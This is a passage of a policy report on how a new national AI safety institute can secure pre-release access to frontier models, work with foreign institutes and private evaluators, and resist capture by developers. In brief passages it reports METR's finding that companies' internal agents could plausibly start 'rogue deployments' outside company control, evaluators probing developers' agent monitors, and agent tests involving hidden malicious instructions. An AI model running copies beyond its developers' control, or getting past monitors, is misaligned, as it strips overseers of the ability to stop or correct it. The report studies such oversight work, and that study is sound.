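Testers can do little with a few days of access if the developer limits how much they can run at once. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours. Ten such runs would take almost 18 days one after another, but less than two days in parallel. GPT-6.2 Astra was faster, with a median of 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens a run, or about 4.7 million tokens an hour. News reports of a solution in about five hours probably refer to its fastest run. Ten parallel runs would need about 47 million tokens an hour, and the access agreement should guarantee that rate. Money is a smaller problem than the rate limit, since the median cost was $168 a run.

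Two to four weeks' notice gives staff time to finish other work and book computing time, but not to build a new test. The cybersecurity test Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and OpenAI's models solved it the first time the institute used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A body needs its hardest tests ready before it knows which model it will get. It should also ask the developer to report any changes between the model version it tests and the final one, and to leave a day or two for rerunning the main tests.

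The developer should name an engineer who can fix faults during the test and explain how the model uses tools. The joint American and British team that tested o1 had to work around such problems. The engineer can help the model perform well but should not choose the tasks or mark the answers.

When a model runs on a developer's servers, the developer can usually see every question the testers send. The developer might learn secret details about weapons from the questions, or later train a new model on them, which would make the next scores meaningless. The agreement should ban any use of the questions for training, name the few people who may read the logs and set a date for deleting them. The body also needs its own full logs in case an agent does something it shouldn't, as happened at the UK institute in 2026. For the most secret questions, the body should insist on a government-approved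 system that the developer's staff can't read.

Confidentiality clauses can reasonably cover trade secrets and the launch date, but they should not cover the fact that a body had access. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the UK institute their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models it tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). When newspapers reported in September that a developer had withheld a model, outsiders had no official list to check. A new body could avoid this by publishing, after each release, whether it had access to the model beforehand, for how many days and with which safeguards.

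Developers will want to read a report before publication for good reasons, such as correcting errors and removing instructions that would help attackers. Ten working days should be enough. After that, the body should be free to publish, and it should decide the final wording itself.

The parties should also agree in advance on what happens after an adverse finding. The UK institute takes no responsibility for release decisions, so a developer can legally launch a model whatever the tests find. A useful clause would make the developer reply in writing within five working days, let the body retest any fix, and let it warn ministers and the national cyber agency at once. Something similar happened with Zero Energy, when the prime minister had the findings before he spoke publicly about AI risks on 30 November, and the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to revisit their risk assessments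 as soon as the results came out. But GPT-6.2 Astra had already been on the market for about two weeks. A one-page summary on the day of release would have given companies a fairer warning.

### Voluntary agreements and legal powers

The US centre signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release, but the announcement did not state a number of days for access or any rules on publication. The centre added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in 2026, and in May of that year the Commerce Department took its description of those agreements offline. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the centre's agreements as covering national security risks, mainly cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The other terms are largely unknown to the public.

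Britain has published its 2025 memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, which combine safety work with wider economic cooperation and are not legally binding. Neither commits the company to giving the AI Security Institute a particular model by a particular date. The institute also has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. The Indian Express reported that the institute gets models before deployment under voluntary agreements, but the government has not published the practical terms.

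The European Union has legal powers to obtain access. Under Articles 91 and 92 of its AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can demand documents from makers of general-purpose models, and can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

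These powers are much weaker before release. The Act covers models that a company puts on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and largely exempts research and testing before that point. The AI Office may evaluate a model when the documents are not enough to judge whether the company complies, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole Union. Neither ground would reliably give the Office access to a model two weeks before launch. A voluntary agreement may still give the EU's testers access before release.

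Another EU body, the cybersecurity agency ENISA, had to negotiate for access, as other bodies did. It began testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September 2026 after months of talks and still had no access to the newer Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. ENISA is separate from the AI Office, so its wait doesn't mean the Act failed.

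| Route | Can the developer refuse? | What the public can find out |
|---|---|---|
| US centre's agreements | Yes | A general outline |
| US framework under the June 2026 order | Yes | The order, but not the framework |
| UK arrangements | Yes | Memoranda of intent; no list of models tested |
| EU AI Act | Only at the risk of a fine, once the model is on the EU market | The powers and maximum fines |

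### The American order of June 2026

President Trump's order of 2 June created another voluntary route, run mainly by security agencies. The government uses classified benchmarking to measure a model's cyber abilities and decide whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA runs the benchmarking, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), and Davis Wright Tremaine thought the assessments might build on the US centre's work. Once the model has been assessed, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Under the order, these provisions cannot be read as a mandatory licence or permit.

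"Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a developer that offers five days complies. NTD's *Trump Signs AI 'Cyber Defense' Executive Order* (2026) described the period as 30 days before full public release, but Taft reads it as ending earlier, when the trusted partners get the model. If Taft is right, a foreign institute that Washington treats as a partner has to wait for the American review and may also need American approval.

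The order also sets conditions on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and nondisclosure. These may encourage developers to take part, but they don't help results reach the public. Officials had until 1 August to design the framework, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that they finished at about that time. The White House then decided not to publish the framework, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Developers outside the talks, foreign governments and most researchers therefore can't see how the process is supposed to work.

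### The dispute over British access

In April 2026 the UK institute tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic shut both down worldwide while it worked out how to comply, according to teiss' *Anthropic's Mythos shutdown highlights growing role of AI export controls*. On 16 June a British minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

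Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute first. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations did get access. Anthropic didn't explain the decision. It announced that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that it was coordinating with the US government to add more partners (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). This restriction can't be the whole explanation, because the institute was able to test Mythos 5 when Anthropic restricted that model to selected American organisations too (Ticong, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

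On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said it had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". A British official confirmed the request, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard. The White House did not comment publicly.

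That month, Byrne (2026), who chairs Parliament's Business and Trade Committee, complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to the committee's request for a meeting. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Byrne that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, but he did not explain who had decided to exclude the institute. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, as ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported.

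The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its position after lobbying by Narayan. The next day he announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He described the talks as an effort to "retain" access, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. Narayan didn't name Mythos 5.1, so his statement doesn't show whether the institute ever received it.

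*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, which fits the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. For Mythos 5.1, the gap lasted at least 40 days from its launch. Either period would be long enough for a developer to launch a model and customers to start relying on it.

By December the institute was again getting access to models before release, at least from OpenAI, which said the institute had tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked developers to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluations, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He announced new money and a plan for international standards, but no power to make developers hand over their models.

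### Who can take access away

A developer can block early access by declining to hand over a model, and its home government can do so by asking the developer to wait or by restricting exports. Public evidence doesn't show which of these explains the restriction on Mythos 5.1. Butcher wrote that a White House order prompted Anthropic's restriction, but Politico described a request and reported it more than three weeks after the launch. The request may have been made before the report, or Anthropic may have restricted access before receiving it. The American official's claim about "every" model is also hard to reconcile with the British tests of GPT-6 Astra, unless the American review of that model had already finished.

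Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth" and called for mandatory testing. On 4 September, the chair of the Commons science committee had asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). A legal duty to submit models for testing would help with those that companies sell in Britain, but it would probably not have given the institute access to Mythos 5.1, which only American organisations could use.

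A country could pass a broader law requiring any company that sells AI there to submit all its advanced models, but the company might still be unable to comply. If an American export order forbade what a British or Australian law required, a Californian company would very likely obey the American order and might leave the smaller market. The country would still be exposed to the model, because an agent running on foreign servers can break into a local hospital's network whether or not the model is sold there.

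Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey propose that governments negotiate access guarantees with one another and list the loss of access to advanced AI as a national risk. A guarantee would work better here than a domestic law because it would bind the government that can block the developer. It could, for example, limit the American review to ten working days and let British testing start automatically afterwards. But a president could still break it, and Narayan himself said that a country using someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

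Being useful to developers and their home government also gives a body some protection. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" partly because the UK institute has more capacity than its American counterpart. A small new body won't have that advantage, though it may offer tests that nobody else does. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute was more pessimistic, calling any British AI strategy that relies on the institute beyond the next two years "unserious". The return of access within weeks suggests that he was too gloomy about the autumn, but a founder should still plan for a year without early access.

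### Testing without early access

Staff can test a model through its public interface, but only from the day of release. The developer's misuse filters may block their accounts, so the body should ask for an exemption well in advance. Staff can't test this way if the model isn't open to the public. Google kept Gemini 4 Argon from the public at launch, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), and only approved partners could use Mythos 5.1. The strongest models may therefore be the hardest to test through a public interface.

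A government can also get access as a customer. Narayan said that advanced AI had helped find and fix more than a thousand security weaknesses in two government pilots. A contract for such work could let the safety body test the same model. According to NIST, the US centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to support evaluations during procurement. Few small countries buy enough AI to dictate terms, but a company that wants a government contract has a reason to cooperate.

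Testers have the most freedom with open-weight models, because they can remove safeguards and train the model further without showing a developer their questions. The US centre tested one such model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. Open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by only a few months on the UK institute's cyber tests, so a body that tested only open-weight models could still give its ministers a fair idea of what closed models could do a few months earlier. It would also know the capabilities of models that any criminal can already download.

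Other useful work doesn't require access to unreleased models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the UK institute help set requirements for the private firms that will check AI in critical infrastructure. They also propose research on tracing AI agents' actions and on verification, which could help countries check one another's compliance with an agreement. They warn against overstretching the institute's technical staff. A body with ten technical staff could probably take on only one of these projects while continuing its testing.

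## Working with other governments, research groups and private evaluators

Other governments, universities and private evaluators can do some of the work that a team of ten has no time for. These partners don't build the models, so they gain less than a developer would from a reassuring result. They can also provide test software, translations and specialist knowledge. But a small body should choose its own questions, because a partner will test what worries the partner's government or funders. The small body's staff also need to be able to check a partner's work, and its head should make the final judgement that goes to ministers.

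Checking a partner's results need not cost much. If a partner reports how often a model solved 40 hacking tasks, two people could rerun ten of the tasks, ten times each, in about a week. The computing would cost about $1,000 at roughly $10 a run, the average in AISI's study with Irregular. The testers would need the partner's tasks, settings and transcripts, so the body should ask for these before it signs an agreement.

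### Agreements between institutes

Britain and the United States agreed a memorandum on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two countries' AI safety institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model and "explore" staff exchanges. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* presented the exchanges as settled. The institutes would share information only as national laws and their contracts allowed, so a contract with a developer may stop one institute from showing the other what it received in confidence.

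The institutes went further than the British summary required. By the end of 2024 they had jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, according to UK AISI's list of its work. But the partnership did not protect Britain when the White House intervened in September 2026, because a memorandum between two testing bodies does not bind the more powerful offices above them.

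The two institutes can still work together quickly. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026, and the institutes published a joint assessment a week later. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test that asks models to exploit 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's software. GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, scored 24%. Kimi K3 also finished the 32-step simulated attack "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate from 2% to 40%. The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they called the results preliminary.

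Australia signed its memorandum with Britain on 25 May 2026. The two countries aim to share information and expertise, do joint research and support the international network of institutes, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* added that the agreement would "open the door" to staff exchanges. Neither document gives the number of posts or a date for the first exchange, and neither mentions access to the other country's secret tests. The lack of detail is understandable, since the Australian institute had only just appointed its head and had little to offer Britain.

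A founder should ask for something more definite, such as a six-month placement for one engineer on the partner's team during a joint test. For a body with 20 technical staff, this would use 2.5% of its technical staff time for the year. The engineer would learn how experienced testers judge a strange result, which is hard to learn from a manual. The two governments should agree beforehand which secrets the engineer may share with colleagues at home.

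### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes formed in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United Kingdom took over as chair from the United States in July 2025, according to THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK's AISI, Elected as Next Chair*. It is the network's coordinator for 2026.

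CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reported that, after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network's members confirmed a new mandate and a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The narrower focus probably helps the network survive, because governments that disagree about regulating AI can still agree on how to count a model's successes.

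According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the members' first shared principles were that evaluators should decide what a test is for before designing it, report enough for others to repeat it and state how uncertain the result is. The members did not settle how much to disclose about dangerous tests. Canada's institute later proposed disclosing aims and methods but withholding hazardous test questions and ways around safeguards.

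The network finished its first guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July. A new body can use it to run existing question sets and can require its contractors to follow it. The Australian Government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* says the guide does not cover building new tests, interpreting results, testing agents or running uplift studies. A team that starts by testing hacking agents will therefore need other guidance for now. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reported that members plan to work on agents next.

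### What the joint tests found

A government can join an international testing exercise before it has a safety body of its own. In February 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its second joint exercise, on how to test models in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Australia had no institute at the time, so it used researchers from Data61, part of the national science agency CSIRO, as the Australian Government explained in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

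The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. Every network member except the United States took part, although the cyber testers used the US centre's version of Cybench. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reported the results without naming the models.

| | Leaks of sensitive information, and fraud | Cyber attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Singapore | United Kingdom |
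| Other participants' work | Translating tasks and marking answers; France and South Korea also ran variations | Australia and the EU AI Office ran tests; Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse them |
| Models | A large closed model (A) and a smaller open-weight one (B), with two more as judges | Two open-weight models (E and F) |
| Tasks | 156 in each of nine languages | 40 from Cybench and 79 from an easier set, Intercode |
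| Average result | Safe behaviour in about 46% of tasks for A and 23% for B | Success on Intercode of 67.5% for E and 56.5% for F; on Cybench, 10.5% and 8.2% |

The nine languages were English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. An agent passed if it refused a harmful request, ignored a malicious instruction hidden in a file, or asked for clarification when a task was risky. The best pass rates were 60–70%, and only in a few categories, compared with about 99% in the previous exercise, which used ordinary conversation. The models and topics had also changed, so the drop is only weak evidence that agents are harder to make safe.

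The Farsi results show why local experts matter. Model B leaked sensitive information less often in Farsi than in English. Canada's institute, which ran the Farsi work, found that the models often could not finish the harmful task because they failed to use their tools properly in Farsi. It expected them to become less safe in Farsi as their skills improved. A team that saw only the scores would have taken the lower leak rate as a sign of greater safety.

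The AI judges were unreliable too. One disagreed with human markers on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. Both were usually more lenient than the humans, and they disagreed with them most in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A country that wants to test models in a language with little training data therefore can't rely on AI judges alone.

Some failures came from the tests themselves. Translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the software tool the agent had to use, so the tool stopped working. On Intercode, a keyword search found signs of faults such as missing files and failed downloads in 40% of Model F's failed runs and 13% of Model E's. One task gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. The scores probably understate what the models could do.

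Small samples weakened the comparisons between languages. Singapore ran each model once in each language, and a pass rate from 156 tasks has a standard error of about four percentage points. Model A scored ten points higher in English than in Farsi, so that difference could be chance.

The report also contains a mistake in its summary of findings, which swaps the results of two models. The detailed analysis found that Model E did worse at high "temperature", a setting that makes a model's answers more varied, while Model F hardly changed. Anyone who read only the summary would have adjusted the wrong model.

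Its advice on computing budgets also soon needed updating. Doubling the cap from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens had produced almost no extra successes, but Seah and colleagues warned that stronger models might behave differently. AISI's 2026 tests with larger caps showed that they did.

Even with these faults, the exercise saved each participant a lot of work. Two models attempting 156 tasks produce 312 records in each language. At ten minutes a record, marking one language takes one person 52 hours, or about seven working days. A country marking all nine languages alone would need 468 hours, or more than 12 weeks of one person's time, and would have to find speakers of each language.

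### Universities and public laboratories

Public laboratories are often the best source of experts for weapons-related tests, because some of their staff already have security clearance. The US centre draws on specialists from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce, and its agreements with developers allow for classified testing, according to ExecutiveGov. A small country could borrow a virologist from its public health laboratory for a few weeks a year.

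Universities are good at building public tests, as Carnegie Mellon did with ExploitBench. They work more slowly than developers release models, so a body should ask them for new tests and reviews of its methods, not for results within two weeks. It should also ask which researchers receive money or computing power from developers. NIST runs a consortium in which outside organisations contribute expertise, data or models under research agreements. Any organisation with something to contribute can join, including developers, so membership alone does not qualify an organisation as an independent reviewer.

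Partners could cooperate more easily if they didn't have to share confidential material. In March 2026, CAISI announced a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for computing across organisations (CAISI, 2026). They will study ways to evaluate a model when the model, the test questions or the underlying data must stay confidential. If this works, a safety body could test a developer's model without showing the developer its questions, and two governments could compare results without exchanging weapons data. This is still a research project, so a new body shouldn't rely on it when planning secret tests.

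The European Union's AI Act gives outside scientists a formal role. Under Article 68, the Commission selects a scientific panel whose members must be independent of AI developers. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at Union level, and the Commission can then evaluate the model. Member states can also ask the panel's experts for help with enforcement, which should help smaller states most. Countries outside the EU could copy the alert, which lets scientists raise a concern without waiting for an official to ask.

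### Private evaluators

A small body can hire private evaluators to build tasks, try to break into its sandbox or review a finding before publication. Irregular has experience with cyber tests, Apollo Research with models that might deceive their developers, and METR with agents that work for long periods on their own. The body should own any tasks it pays for, receive the full transcripts and be free to publish. It can first ask an evaluator to repeat a test whose result the body already knows. It should also check the evaluator's security. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached sensitive information.

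Private evaluators sometimes see more than governments do. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more non-public information and editorial independence for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) than evaluators had previously received. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning copies running outside the company's control, but could not have made them hard to shut down. A pre-launch product test would probably have missed this risk, because it arises from how companies use AI internally.

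### Embedded evaluators and the role of government

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Shorter projects suggest this could be useful. In March a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. In October employees of METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, did similar work at OpenAI, again with new findings.

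But developers can still limit evaluators' access or stop using them, as the Associated Press pointed out in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. This is an old complaint. In a discussion of *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a member of SecureBio, a group that tests for biological risks, wanted the US government to require developers to let such groups test models before release, rather than leave the decision to each company.

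Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, raised a different objection. He asked the Associated Press "what role does government testing actually play" if the largest companies are encouraged to test themselves or hire outsiders. His question is fair, because the Trump administration has asked companies for "self-policing" but hasn't said how it will monitor them.

Unlike embedded evaluators, government testers can use classified information about weapons, run the same test on every developer's models and advise ministers without a client's permission. They can also do some of the evaluators' work, as the UK institute did when it stress-tested developers' internal monitors, but embedded evaluators are better placed to see how one company behaves day to day. The two would complement each other well if the evaluators could send their full findings to the government body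 without the developer's approval. Otherwise, ministers would get only the findings the company had agreed to share.

A government could also do most of the assessing itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argued that, with only about five leading developers, government-run assessments might be faster than creating an industry of private assessors. But the framework it reviewed would let a developer release its model if the US centre missed a deadline, so the centre would need enough staff to finish on time. If a government relied on private assessors, it would need fewer testers of its own, but it would still need some to catch the assessors' mistakes.

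### Who pays the partners, and what they want

An evaluator that developers pay has a reason to avoid findings that could lose it a client. An evaluator that takes no fees can still depend on developers, because it can't test an unreleased model if the company withdraws access. METR acknowledges that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens. This support doesn't make METR's findings wrong, and several of its reports are unwelcome to the companies. But a government that hires an evaluator should know how much of the evaluator's income and computing comes from developers, and should not rely on it alone to judge a model from a developer that pays it.

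Philanthropy reduces that dependence and can bring in a lot of money. METR raised commitments of about $71m in the six months to August 2026, seven times the US centre's annual appropriation. It also has support from the Audacious Project, a philanthropic funding programme. METR's plans for the $71m include studying autonomous abilities and tracking whether AI speeds up its own development. These subjects are important, but a ministry worried mainly about fraud in Kiswahili would choose others. The tests donors fund will also depend on whether they expect AI to cause a catastrophe or think the danger is exaggerated.

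A public body that accepts philanthropic money should therefore publish its list of planned tests first and take grants only for work already on the list. Limiting grants to 10% of its budget would also help, because the body could then survive if the donor left. For Australia's institute, that limit would be about A$745,000 a year, enough for two posts at the full cost estimated earlier.

Allied governments have commercial interests as well. CAISI wrote in February 2026 that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. The joint report on Kimi K3 found that the Chinese model trailed the best American ones. The finding may be sound, but the U.S. government had more reason to publish it than to publish a bad result for OpenAI. Britain also has reasons to please developers, since its memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI cover economic cooperation. The UK institute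 reduced the risk of selective publication by releasing its own results on American models, and any body that joins a joint test should remain free to do the same.

### How to use 20 technical staff

A country with 20 technical staff could build a team for every main risk, rely mostly on joint tests, or specialise and use partners for the rest.

| Plan | Possible use of 20 posts | Main advantage | Main weakness |
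|---|---|---|---|
| Full team | Four on each of five risks | Its own view of every risk | No team big enough to test unreleased models |
| Mostly joint tests | Fifteen on joint tests, five on national questions | Wide coverage for little money | Partners set the subjects and the pace |
| Specialise | Ten on one subject, five on joint tests, five checking partners' results | One strong team that others need | Relies on others for most risks |

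With two-year terms, about four of the full team's 20 posts would be vacant at any time, leaving about three people for each risk. Three people can repeat a published test, but they can't finish it before a model's launch.

Joint tests suit questions that change slowly, such as how well safeguards work across languages. The network's second and third exercises were five months apart, but a developer may give testers only two weeks. Two experienced institutes can work together much faster, as they did with Kimi K3. A new body has to show it is useful before a partner will include it in such work.

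Specialising is the best choice for most countries of this size. The ten specialists would be enough to test unreleased models in their own subject, and the five checkers would partly protect the government from a partner's mistakes or self-interest. If a partner lost access to new models, as Britain did for a time in 2026, the country could still test models in one subject itself.

A new body should contribute work on a subject that its partners need and cannot easily cover themselves. For example, Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third joint exercise, and Canada supplied Farsi expertise. A country with strong computer scientists might work on ways to verify compliance with AI agreements. IFP recommends that national institutes work together to build this verification capacity and to write guidelines for the risks of using AI to automate AI research.

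## How support from developers can bias a public body

Developers can offer a safety body more than its other partners can: unreleased models, free model credits, computing power, training and the time of the engineers who built the systems. They also have the most to gain from a favorable report. Bias is more likely to come from honest staff who become lenient toward a company without being asked than from outright bribery, which is unlikely. Staff may fear losing the company's help, depend on it for facts, share its outlook, hope to work there, or test mainly what its tools make easy to test.

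### What capture means for a body that only tests

Researchers usually call this problem regulatory capture, in which a public body drifts towards serving the industry it oversees. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally get the regulation they want and benefit from it. In his account, they offer politicians votes and money in return for subsidies or rules that keep out competitors.

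*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, sets a stricter standard for proving capture. A critic has to show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended and caused this shift. The book also distinguishes strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where regulation still helps but less than it should. Weak capture is the more realistic danger for an AI safety body, because even a timid one will probably find some faults that ministers would not otherwise hear about.

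A body that only tests can't grant licences or keep competitors out of the market, so it has less to offer companies than the regulators Stigler described. But it can offer a government's reassurance, which is valuable to a company. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's wider definition of regulatory capture, which fits such a body better because it covers special interests' influence on any form of state intervention.

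Requiring intent is also too strict for a founder's purposes. If a nervous head softens a report, the report misleads ministers whether or not the developer wanted it softened. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that capture need not involve corruption. It adds that AI could threaten the incomes of lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry, so a founder should expect pressure from them too.

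### Fear of losing the help

On IFP's cost assumptions, a body with Australia's budget of about A$7.5m a year would have roughly A$500,000 for computing. Suppose a developer gives it another A$2m a year in model credits. The gift is about a fifth of the body's total resources but four fifths of its computing. The head hires engineers to use the credits and promises ministers results that depend on them. A year later, the testers find something that would embarrass the developer. The head has a reason to soften the headline, allow another round of comments or put off the follow-up test. The developer doesn't have to threaten anything, and may never learn that its gift had this effect.

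The best evidence that this kind of dependence changes findings comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required its more polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial at 473 plants. Half of the plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other half, the researchers changed four things:

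- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the work.
- They sent independent technicians, unannounced, to repeat a random fifth of the readings.
- In the second year, they tied the auditors' pay to their accuracy.

Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely put a reading within the legal limit, often only just within it. The changes reduced this by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Auditors who worked at both kinds of plant reported more truthfully where the plant had not chosen and paid them. Plants in the treatment group also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut it the most.

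Gujarat already had safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row and could lose their licence over an inaccurate report. These rules did not stop the false readings. The plants outside the treatment group that reported a payment paid about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit would have cost more than that at most plants, so some auditors probably never took all the measurements.

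These results apply most directly to private evaluators whom developers choose and pay. A national safety body doesn't depend on commissions for its income, and a developer can't hire a rival body in its place. But developers can choose which governments get early access to their models, so a body that needs this access has a motive to please developers, though a weaker one than the auditors had.

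The treated plants got all four changes, so the trial can't show which mattered most, although Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own. A body that put the gifts it received into a neutral pool, but had nobody recheck its results, would be copying only part of the combination that worked.

### Money with a deadline attached

Industry money can affect a public body's work even when the law makes every company pay. In 1992 the US Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, charge drug companies for reviewing their products. In return, the agency had to finish nine in ten reviews on time or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in funding for staff.

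*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined how the deadlines affected when medicines were approved. Priority medicines have a six-month deadline, and one still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the likelihood had fallen almost twelvefold. Approvals showed no such peak before the deadlines existed.

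Carpenter and colleagues then followed 337 new drugs the FDA approved between 1993 and 2007. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later getting a new "black-box" safety warning, the most serious kind, and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli dispute the safety result in *Time Enough for Safety*. After removing what they considered errors from the data and allowing for other explanations, they found no robust or statistically significant link between approval near a deadline and later safety problems. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so he was defending his employer, but Carpenter had already admitted missing four or five warnings in an earlier study. His corrected figures, reported in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety*,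 show serious safety problems for 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. That is about 13 drugs against 11, so a few disputed warnings could change the result. The rush before deadlines seems well established, but its effect on patients is uncertain.

A body that doesn't license products may still rush a test, though it has no approvals to rush, if a donor expects results before launch day. The steps it skips will probably be those that outsiders can't see, such as reading transcripts.

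The fees did speed up approvals. The median time fell from 29 months in 1987 to 17 months within two years of the new law, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review for emergency doctors. But the same review warned that fees give Congress less reason to fund the agency. The charge for each application rose from $100,000 in 1993 to almost $2.4m in 2016, and by 2008 fees paid for about half of the agency's drug reviews. Likewise, a finance ministry could cut a safety body's computing budget if a developer donated computing, and after a few years the body could not manage without the donor. Gifts are also riskier than compulsory fees in one respect, because an annoyed donor can stop giving.

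### Relying on what the developer tells the testers

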